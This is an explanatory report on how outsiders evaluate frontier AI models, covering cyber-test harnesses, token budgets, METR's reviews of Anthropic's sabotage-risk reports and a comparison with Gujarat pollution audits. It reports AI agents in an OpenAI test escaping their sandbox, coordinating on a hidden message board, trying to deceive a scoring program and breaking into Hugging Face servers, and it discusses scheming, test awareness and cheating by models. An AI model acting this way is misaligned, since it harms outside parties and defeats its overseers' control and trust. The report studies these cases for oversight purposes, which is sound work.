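On tests of buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the space reserved for it, the harness affected the score much more than the number of attempts did. Twenty tries with Meta's prompt raised the score from 0.02 to 0.20, and all of those successes were partial solutions. A single try in the Naptime harness scored 0.71.

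The effect was smaller in the memory corruption tests, in which the model has to make a program crash. For the 20 attempts with Meta's prompt, Glazunov and Brand added a tool that detects crashes more reliably. That tool alone raised the single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32, and Naptime raised it only to 0.36. Most of the single-attempt improvement therefore came from detecting successes that Meta's procedure could miss. Naptime helped mainly when the model had many attempts.

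Glazunov and Brand also found that scores were too high because some of the programs contained an unintended, easy way to cause a crash. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

AI Lab Watch summarises the re-test as an increase from 5% to 100%. Those figures are correct, but they apply to only one of the two test categories, using the strongest model and at least ten attempts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, rose only from 0.01 to 0.04 on a single attempt at the buffer overflow tests, because a model needs some ability before it can use the tools. The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, scored 0.26 in 20 attempts, and up to 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a flaw.

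The re-test included two OpenAI models and two Google models but none of Meta's. It refuted Meta's inference from low scores that language models in general lacked the ability. It did not show that Meta had underestimated its own models, although the earlier of the two posts describes the episode that way. Glazunov and Brand partly agreed with Meta's conclusion, since they thought models still needed substantial progress before they could affect security researchers' daily work. Meta may have been right about the danger in 2024, but its test could not have detected the danger if it had existed.

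Meta's practice seems to have changed little. According to the earlier post, CyberSecEval 3 mentioned the lack of tools and written reasoning as a limitation but used the same method.

### Budgets that hide what a model can do

A model with good tools can still fail because it runs out of tokens. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The institute tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated attacks, one of 32 steps on a company's network and one of 7 steps on an industrial control system.

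Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget:

*score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)*

Each tenfold increase in the budget therefore adds about the same amount, *b*, to the score. The 59% is the largest gain rather than a typical one.

The effect also appears on shorter tasks. UK AISI found that models needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks in its suite of narrow hacking tasks, and some of these took up to 50 million. An evaluator that stopped earlier would have recorded these tasks as beyond the models' ability.

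A small token budget may become more misleading as models improve. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model could use 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. It could also summarise its earlier work when the conversation grew too long, and submit up to 999 answers. The paper also reused UK AISI's results from two sets of hacking tests.

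Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Testing only at one small budget could therefore miss some of the progress between generations. This is a particular problem for a developer that bases its safeguards on whether a new model scores much higher than the last one.

The size of the effect varied by benchmark, and some of it depended on feedback that real users may not have. In half of the main experiment, the researchers told the model whether each submission was correct. This feedback mattered most on general expert questions and software problems. Someone attacking a computer usually gets such feedback from the computer, but someone planning a biological experiment may have to carry it out to learn whether the plan was sound. The results for hacking therefore transfer more easily to real misuse than the results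 for expert questions.

Some of the samples were also small. The mathematics results come from 12 problems, and the simulated company network is a single long task. McFadyen and colleagues used simple methods and regard their results as a lower bound on what more specialised elicitation could achieve.

Outsiders' own tests have the same limitation. On the 32-step attack, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 up to 100 million tokens, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 10 million. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. These figures are comparable because both models had the same maximum budget, but they can be compared with the older models only at up to 10 million tokens.

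A test with a very large budget can overstate the risk if few attackers could afford it. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing results across the whole range of budgets, to show both what a well-funded group could do and what almost anyone could. The same reasoning applies to safeguards, since one that stops a casual user may not stop an expert with time and money. Outside testers have found weaknesses in the safeguards of several leading models.

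### When a model suspects a test

Larger budgets and better tools help only if the model tries to do the task. Apollo Research's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5, described earlier, left some doubt about whether the model was trying. It scored at least 99.6% on every version, but its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 52% of samples.

The details that gave the model a motive to fail, such as the risk that high scores would block its release, probably also made it suspicious. Leaving out those details removes the suspicion, but also the temptation that the test is supposed to study.

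The high scores still provide some reassurance. Nearly all the answers were correct, so the model must have answered correctly in most of the 48% of samples without clear signs of suspicion. But it may have been suspicious in some of those samples without writing it down.

Apollo could report the problem only because OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning, as OpenAI has done for Apollo and METR since GPT-5. If Apollo had seen only the answers, it would have had no reason to doubt the model's perfect score.

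### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

A year earlier, in May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (a document that describes the model's tests and risks) reported that Apollo had tested an early version and advised against deploying it inside or outside the company. Apollo gave this advice because the early version schemed and deceived so often when deception was useful for reaching a goal.

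Anthropic did not release that version. It said Apollo's results largely matched its own, and it blamed most of the behaviour on a known fault that made the model too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up. Most of Apollo's tests were likely to bring out this fault because they instructed the model to pursue a goal at all costs, but Apollo saw similar, milder behaviour without such an instruction. Anthropic continued training the model and then released it as Claude Opus 4. Based on its own tests, Anthropic judged that the final version deceived about as often as other recent models and no longer behaved so extremely.

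The system card doesn't establish that Apollo stopped a dangerous release, because developers replace most early versions anyway and Anthropic says it had already found the problem. Apollo's test gave the public a frank outside opinion of a version that nobody outside Anthropic would otherwise have known about. The more important judgement, that the final model was acceptable, was based on Anthropic's tests. Repeating Apollo's test on the final version would have shown whether Apollo agreed that the problem was gone.

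### Two developers test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards for the exercise so that the tests would measure the models' own behaviour.

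Rival developers have the skill and computing power that many outside evaluators lack, but they also have a reason to make each other look bad, so their most credible findings are those that favoured the competitor. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to get around their safety training.

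OpenAI also found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, so they made fewer false statements but also gave fewer useful answers. Whether this is a strength depends on how the evaluator values refusals, and the two companies had designed their tests around different priorities. A developer may have trained its own models with similar tests in mind, which would disadvantage the rival's models even if nobody intended it.

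The exchange came too late to affect the release of any of these models. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier that month, so the models Anthropic had tested were no longer OpenAI's newest. The findings were more useful as a check on each company's methods, since one company's tests can reveal problems in the other's models that the developer's own tests were not designed to find.

### When outsiders agree with the developer

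Most outside tests of dangerous capabilities at least partly agree with the developer's own results. Anthropic's account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is typical. It describes the company's biological tests, then reports that expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, produced results "in line with these findings".

The experts, from the consultancy Deloitte, questioned the model over three days and reported on whether releasing it without stronger safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. Some thought the model made too many critical mistakes to help anyone complete an attack, while others pointed to notable improvements in its knowledge. Anthropic published both opinions. It also tested both the ordinary model and a version with the safeguards removed, so refusals would not have hidden what the model knew.

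But Deloitte had also helped produce the results that its experts were confirming. It graded the plans in the bioweapons planning experiment, helped develop the long virology tasks and worked with Anthropic on the human scores for another virology test. Counting the red-teaming, it took part in four of the six biological evaluations. If Deloitte's specialists underestimated how useful a partly correct plan would be to an attacker, the same mistake could have affected both the original results and the confirmation. A team not involved in the other tests would have provided a better check.

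Anthropic had no detailed results of its own on chemical, radiological and nuclear risks for outsiders to confirm. It used analysis by the UK and US AI safety institutes for chemical risks, and the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks. The nuclear agency gives Anthropic only general measures and guidance, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results. There are good reasons to keep such findings secret, but readers then have to trust both the outsider's judgement and the developer's summary of it without seeing the evidence.

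Government testers have published much more in other areas. US AISI (2024), the institute that later became CAISI, ran pre-release tests of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. The report gives the hacking success rate for each category of task, the number of messages the model sent before submitting an answer, and the instructions for the automatic grader. Readers can use these details to judge whether the model had a fair chance to succeed. However, customers could not consult the report at launch because it came out four weeks later.

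When an outside evaluator and a developer both report a low score, their agreement is most informative if the outsider tried harder than the developer and tested a version of the model that answers dangerous questions. AI Lab Watch notes that external tests sometimes suggest stronger capabilities than the companies' own tests do. Even a few such cases are a reason to ask how much effort went into the outside tests that matched the developers' results.

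### Government tests of DeepSeek's models

Outsiders who test a model without its developer's help avoid the pressure of depending on that developer. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and computing credits. Of the nine sets of tests it lists from March 2023 to April 2025, seven were partnerships with the developer. The other two tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models.

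METR evaluated these models much as it did the others, comparing them with human experts on multi-step tasks and adapting the harness to give each model a good chance of succeeding. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) found that R1 performed about as well on AI research tasks as GPT-4o and DeepSeek's previous model, V3. R1 had attracted worldwide attention for its results on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, but METR's result suggested that the skill R1 showed on those benchmarks did not carry over fully to long research tasks.

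The US government's CAISI published a broader and much more critical evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best American model scored higher than DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were easier to misuse, and that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini cost about a third less than V3.1 for similar performance.

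These results don't show that DeepSeek had exaggerated. When it released an updated R1 in May 2025, DeepSeek said the model was approaching the performance of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's comparison included neither of those models. It did include GPT-5, which was released more than two months after the updated R1, but a model can perform clearly worse than GPT-5 and still be close to o3.

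CAISI also had an interest in the outcome. It is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the government's AI plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models. The Commerce Secretary presented the findings as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Such an evaluator has less reason than a paid contractor to excuse a Chinese developer's mistakes, but more reason to choose comparisons that make the models look weak or unsafe.

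This interest is a reason to check CAISI's results rather than dismiss them. Because DeepSeek's models are open, researchers anywhere can rerun the public benchmarks, which makes those scores the hardest for CAISI to distort. CAISI also used private benchmarks that others can't repeat. National interest could more easily have affected the verdict through CAISI's choice of rival models, its cost comparison and its emphasis on particular risks. METR's earlier finding supports the view that DeepSeek's models were weaker on long practical tasks than their benchmark scores suggested. However, METR tested older models on different tasks, so its finding does not confirm the size of the gaps that CAISI reported.

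## Outside reviews of developers' risk reports and incident accounts

A developer's risk report combines test results with facts that outsiders can't measure by running the model, such as how the developer trained it and how closely staff monitor its use. Outsiders can still check the argument built on those facts. An outside reviewer reads the full report, including passages withheld from the public, asks the developer for more evidence, and then publishes an opinion on the argument and on whether the redactions were justified.

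A reviewer starts from the developer's list of dangers and account of the facts, so the reviewer is better able to find a weak step in the developer's argument than something the developer left out. In an independent assessment, the outsider decides which dangers to examine, collects its own evidence and writes its own argument.

METR reviewed three of Anthropic's risk arguments between October 2025 and May 2026. It rated each main claim on whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. METR calls an objection "minor" if it is very unlikely to change the report's conclusion, "significant" if it casts real doubt on a claim but leaves the conclusion standing, and "critical" if it is likely to affect the conclusion. METR can therefore raise any number of significant objections and still agree with the developer. None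 of the three reviews contains a critical objection.

| Argument reviewed | Anthropic's conclusion about the risk | METR's verdict | Objections before revision | Objections after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Very low but not negligible | Agreed | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Very low but not negligible | Agreed | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |
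| Automated-R&D section of the February 2026 risk report (May 2026) | Very low | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |

METR gave the totals for the pilot, and the totals for the other two are counts of the objections it listed. The revisions in the last row are changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

### The pilot review

Anthropic uses "sabotage risk" to mean the danger that a model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Its pilot report covered nine ways this could happen, including a model planting weaknesses in code, corrupting its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company.

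METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed two months of exchanges with Anthropic. Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report, a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and internal evidence about what Opus 4 could do on its own. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research about the early version of Opus 4 that Apollo had advised against deploying.

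METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not suppressed a relevant ability. It planned to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers.

METR's questions led Anthropic to correct an important claim. Anthropic had told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

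The correction weakened Anthropic's argument, which relied partly on reading the model's reasoning to detect bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing about misconduct, the model may learn to stop writing about it without learning to behave better. An outsider testing the finished model would have had great difficulty discovering this pressure.

METR still had three significant objections. It thought Opus 4 might pursue goals Anthropic did not intend without writing anything about them. It also thought evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, could have distorted Anthropic's tests more than the company allowed for. Finally, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

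METR had to take on trust Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing effort had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, because it could not verify them directly. Anthropic withheld these estimates from the public, which was one of the few redactions that affected METR's judgement. On METR's advice, the public report disclosed that Anthropic had shared an estimate with METR.

### The two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

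Anthropic sent METR its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026. METR returned a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic produced a revised report on 3 March. METR published a review of each version, so readers can see which objections the revision resolved. METR recommended reading the review of the February version because it covers the report as METR first received it.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the five passages that the public version omits and answered more than two dozen questions. METR judged that publishing the passages would have some downside for Anthropic and would not greatly improve the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought some of the information in one passage could be public.

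METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but had two major objections. It doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to detect dangerous goals, because a model could recognise many of the artificial scenarios as tests. It had also seen misbehaviour that made it suspect there was more. While measuring time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although the set-ups and detection methods differed.

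METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that better supporting software could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

Anthropic's revision resolved two significant and six minor objections. In February, METR had objected that Anthropic mainly considered dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although other stages of training might also produce them. METR had also asked Anthropic to state more clearly what abilities a model would need for sabotage. Neither objection appears in METR's review of the March version.

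METR changed its rating of only one of 15 claims, moving from "mostly agree" to "agree" that Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. It remained "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from Anthropic's tests. Both major objections also remained.

Another unresolved objection was that Anthropic had left a condition out of the Opus 4.6 report. The pilot report's conclusion applied only as long as no other major AI developer used Claude at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. METR asked Anthropic in February to restore the condition, but it was still missing on 3 March.

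Anthropic told METR privately that one set of experiments, which tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

### When the reviewer agrees but the evidence is inadequate

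The employee survey was also the main evidence in the automated-R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That section covered the risk that a model able to do research by itself could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level AI researcher, and it treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields. Anthropic used a survey because the model had scored at the top of the scale on most of the company's tests of autonomous work.

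Three of the 16 employees had originally thought it likely that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and two had thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR had written that all five changed their answers after the follow-up.

For its May review, METR obtained the survey questions and more information about the follow-up. It learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct result was that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR had repeated a mistaken count in March and discovered the mistake only when Anthropic gave it more detail.

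METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies a more serious problem with the available answers. The lowest answer, "unlikely", covered any probability below 50%. If all 16 employees had believed there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher within three months, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought it met the threshold. Such a result can't support a claim that the risk is very low.

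The survey may also have encouraged low answers. Employees read in its title and opening that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the table with the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic then questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no particular reason to think these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries. METR also doubted that people can judge accurately how AI affects their work, because of its earlier experiment on software developers.

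METR also found a gap in the developer's argument. A model could speed up AI research enormously without replacing researchers, for example by running every experiment while people chose the overall direction. METR was therefore uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to show that the risk was low. This objection shows that a careful reviewer can sometimes identify a danger that the original argument missed.

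METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because, after months of use, there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had largely automated any risky field of science.

Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so METR's agreement supports the conclusion as it stood in May but doesn't show that Anthropic had adequate grounds for it in February.

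METR expected Anthropic to correct the report by disclosing the missing survey answer and stating that the question had assumed only "modest" improvements to the model's supporting software. These changes would make the report more accurate but would not strengthen the survey as evidence.

### Influence or mild endorsement

In all three cases, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, and Anthropic changed, or was expected to change, parts of the argument. This could mean that METR had real influence, or that it gave Anthropic a mild endorsement in exchange for some editing.

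The correction about chain-of-thought training is the best evidence that METR's review influenced Anthropic. Anthropic had given METR an inaccurate answer and found the error after METR asked for details. METR had also advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary training pressure on its models' reasoning, and later welcomed steps that Anthropic proposed for future models. If Anthropic took those steps because of the review, METR influenced how the company trains models as well as how it describes them. But Anthropic's internal reviewers were examining the same report and may have given similar advice.

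The public also learned from the reviews that the survey was weak, that one experiment had methodological problems, and that METR was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide dangerous goals. Anthropic's conclusions alone did not provide this information, and a simple endorsement of them would not have either.

The less favourable reading is based on what the reviews did not change. Anthropic resolved several objections to the Opus 4.6 report in under three weeks, but those that called for new experiments mostly remained. METR raised evaluation awareness in the pilot and again, as a main objection, four months later. Anthropic had released the models before METR published its reviews, and there is no sign that any of the three reviews changed a deployment decision. Anthropic could also have vetoed both of the 2026 reviews, so readers can't assume that they would have seen a much harsher verdict.

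METR's three agreements alone do not show that it was lenient, since a strict reviewer would also have agreed each time if the risk from these models was very low. METR's criticism of the May evidence as inadequate is more informative, because a reviewer that wanted only to please Anthropic would have had no reason to make it.

METR improved Anthropic's arguments and made their weaknesses public, but it has not been shown to have changed the company's risk judgements or decisions. Its ratings of individual claims are more useful than its overall verdicts, which were the same each time.

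Anthropic's next report, published in August 2026, had not been externally reviewed when it appeared. thezvi (2026) notes in a commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request a review but had not done so.

### METR's own assessment of four companies

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR went beyond reviewing a developer's argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR chose the question, which was whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

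Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI development was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources, then considered whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. An outsider that tests only released models can learn little about any of this, because developers may use a more capable model internally for some time before releasing it, or never release it.

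METR concluded that internal agents in February and March plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. This was METR's own judgement about the companies as a group, and none of them had the right to approve the report.

METR wrote a confidential report for each company, and the company decided which of its private facts METR could make public. The company could remove a fact or have METR report it without naming the company. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says that "a number of interesting pieces of color" were removed without notice to readers.

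The report states at the start that, apart from the redactions it mentions, the companies withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is useful assurance about the overall verdict on the four companies, but any detail left out could still matter a great deal to someone interested in only one of them. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is a poor basis for ranking them.

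Any company could also withdraw from the project without public notice until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether others started and then withdrew. If companies with worse results were more likely to withdraw, the published results would be too favourable, just as a developer's best run overstates its average.

METR acknowledged that it wanted to preserve its working relationships with the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Leaving out poorly supported claims is normal, but if METR required stronger support for unflattering claims than for flattering ones, readers could infer less from the absence of criticism in the report.

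### Two accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and METR each published an account on 26 August. METR had investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from the internet, but they escaped through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and also used it as a message board. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. The next day agents used a malicious dataset to obtain confidential information from Hugging Face's servers, and by 13 July they had run code on 41 of the servers and downloaded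 four private code repositories.

The two accounts agree on the main events, the use of the message board and the models involved. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations would be, because METR relied on records from OpenAI and OpenAI drew on METR's findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

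METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains the agents' motives in more detail than early accounts, which suggested that the agents wanted answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for these in Hugging Face's datasets and may not have considered this cheating. OpenAI's technical report likewise describes agents inferring that Hugging Face might host "models, datasets, and solutions" relevant to their tasks.

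METR found that the agents already had a way to obtain the answers. Many of them had tasks that were accidentally impossible because the specified flaw could not be exploited. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the correct one for any task. But they had inferred from the benchmark's paper that the scoring program would also check how they got the flag, which OpenAI's version did not do.

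The agents therefore looked for ways to deceive the scoring program. Some tried to replace the software they were supposed to attack with an easier version, while others tried to alter the records of their own actions. They searched Hugging Face for records of other ExploitGym runs that might reveal how the scoring worked. METR concluded that learning this was the main reason for the attack and that stealing answers was less important.

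METR's explanation changes which precautions look useful. Removing the impossible tasks might have removed the agents' main reason for breaking in, but hiding the answers more carefully would not have. METR's explanation also makes the behaviour look more deliberate than the early reports did. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned task, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board took part.

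METR's evidence for these motives comes largely from the agents' unedited reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. People could not read all of this material, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to review it, though it describes them as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents under study had falsified. The falsifications METR saw were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed others. METR also could not run the research model to see whether the agents would behave differently under other conditions.

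The investigation improved because OpenAI let it continue. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied transcripts covering the vast majority of the relevant activity. As a result, METR substantially expanded and revised its report.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the final version, and it limited METR to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR also revised its emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that it had been conscious that it might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators.

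Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted warning signs that OpenAI acknowledged missing in its own technical report. Around 26 May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a copy of Artifactory. It took that copy offline, added restrictions, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents escaped again the next day.

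OpenAI's account is more credible because it published these failures, but METR did not check whether the list was complete. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned remedies from the review. OpenAI says that external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings.

According to The Decoder, METR had called for outsiders investigating such incidents to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which parts of their training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. The August investigation covered none of these questions.

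## The Gujarat experiment: auditors assigned to factories by lot

METR's reviews can't show what it would have concluded if the companies had had no say in whether it reviewed them, because nobody has tried both arrangements. Duflo and colleagues tried both for factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 2009 and 2010, they let about half of a group of factories choose and pay their own auditors, as usual, and assigned auditors to the other half by lot. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated some of the auditors' measurements so the researchers could check the reports.

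### The old system

3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) traces Gujarat's audits to a 1995 lawsuit in which farmers sued the state government for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste into an irrigation canal. (3ie is a non-profit that helped fund the experiment.) In response, the Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board was responsible for about 20,000 plants and had too few staff to inspect them all.

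The rules for auditors were strict on paper. An audit team needed four qualified members and had to get a new certificate every two years. It could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for filing inaccurate reports.

But plants still chose their auditors and underpaid them. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, or roughly $480 at the time. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees.

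Manufacturers asked the court to abolish the audits, complaining that the board had never done anything with the reports. They lost in 2010. A 2016 Harvard Kennedy School teaching case quotes the ruling, which told the board to make sure the data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office".

### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers assigned 233 of them by lot to new terms and kept the other 240 on the old ones.

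| | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A lottery |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of research money |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, set in advance |
| Back-checks | None announced | 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year |

In a back-check, someone else repeats a sample of an auditor's measurements. In Gujarat, engineering colleges did the back-checks. They were certified to audit a different class of plant, so they would never compete for the audits they were checking. They measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology, typically 10 days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen.

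Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges visit a sample of plants still audited under the old terms. Nobody had told the auditors of those plants to expect the visits, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could then compare the accuracy of reports under the two sets of terms.

### How auditors earned more for accuracy

In the second year, the fee under the new terms depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. For each pollutant the researchers calculated

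*score = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings*

Dividing by the standard deviation puts pollutants with different units on the same scale. The researchers averaged the scores for six measures of water pollution and, separately, for three air pollutants. An auditor's overall score was the average of the two results:

*overall score = (water average + air average) / 2*

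In an invented example, an auditor reports 28 milligrams per litre for biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water. The legal limit is 30. A back-check finds 130, and the standard deviation of back-checks is 203, the actual figure for plants whose waste water received no further treatment. The score for this pollutant is (28 − 130) / 203, or about −0.5. If the other five water scores are −0.4, −0.3, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, the water average is −0.3. Air scores of −0.5, −0.1 and 0 average −0.2. The overall score is the mean of the two averages, −0.25, so the auditor understates pollution by a quarter of a standard deviation on average.

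The fee then depended on the auditor's rank. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Suppose 14 of 20 auditors have scores closer to zero than our invented auditor, who therefore ranks 15th and earns 40,000 rupees per audit. Moving up to 10th place would raise that fee by 12,500 rupees, or 31%, and slipping to 16th would lower it by 5,000 rupees. The average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees, so the bonus did not require a larger budget.

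This formula lets errors in opposite directions cancel out, so it penalises consistent understatement more than imprecision. That suits pollution, which changes from day to day, because an honest auditor's readings will sometimes be above the back-check and sometimes below it. A weakness of ranking is that if every auditor understated pollution by the same amount, half of them would still earn the top fee.

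### What auditors reported under each set of terms

The clearest evidence of false reporting comes from readings of particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke, which the rules limit to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old terms, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did.

Most of the auditors' readings were also just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but the back-checks did not cluster there. They would have if the auditors' pattern had an innocent explanation, either that plants cleaned up only as much as the law required or that the regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants could barely meet.

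The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. Auditors who only wanted to protect dirty clients would have had no reason to make clean ones look worse. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting a figure slightly under the limit was cheaper than taking a proper reading, whatever the plant was emitting.

| | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
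| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: auditors' share of compliant readings minus the back-checks' share | 29 points | 5 points |
| All pollutants: average gap between auditor and back-check | −0.30 standard deviations | −0.09 standard deviations |

Across all pollutants, 56% of back-checks under the old terms were within the limits, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings. The researchers use this difference of 29 percentage points to estimate how often auditors falsely reported compliance. The new terms reduced false reporting by 23 points, or about 80%. The reduction was larger for air pollutants (35 points) than for water pollutants (17 points).

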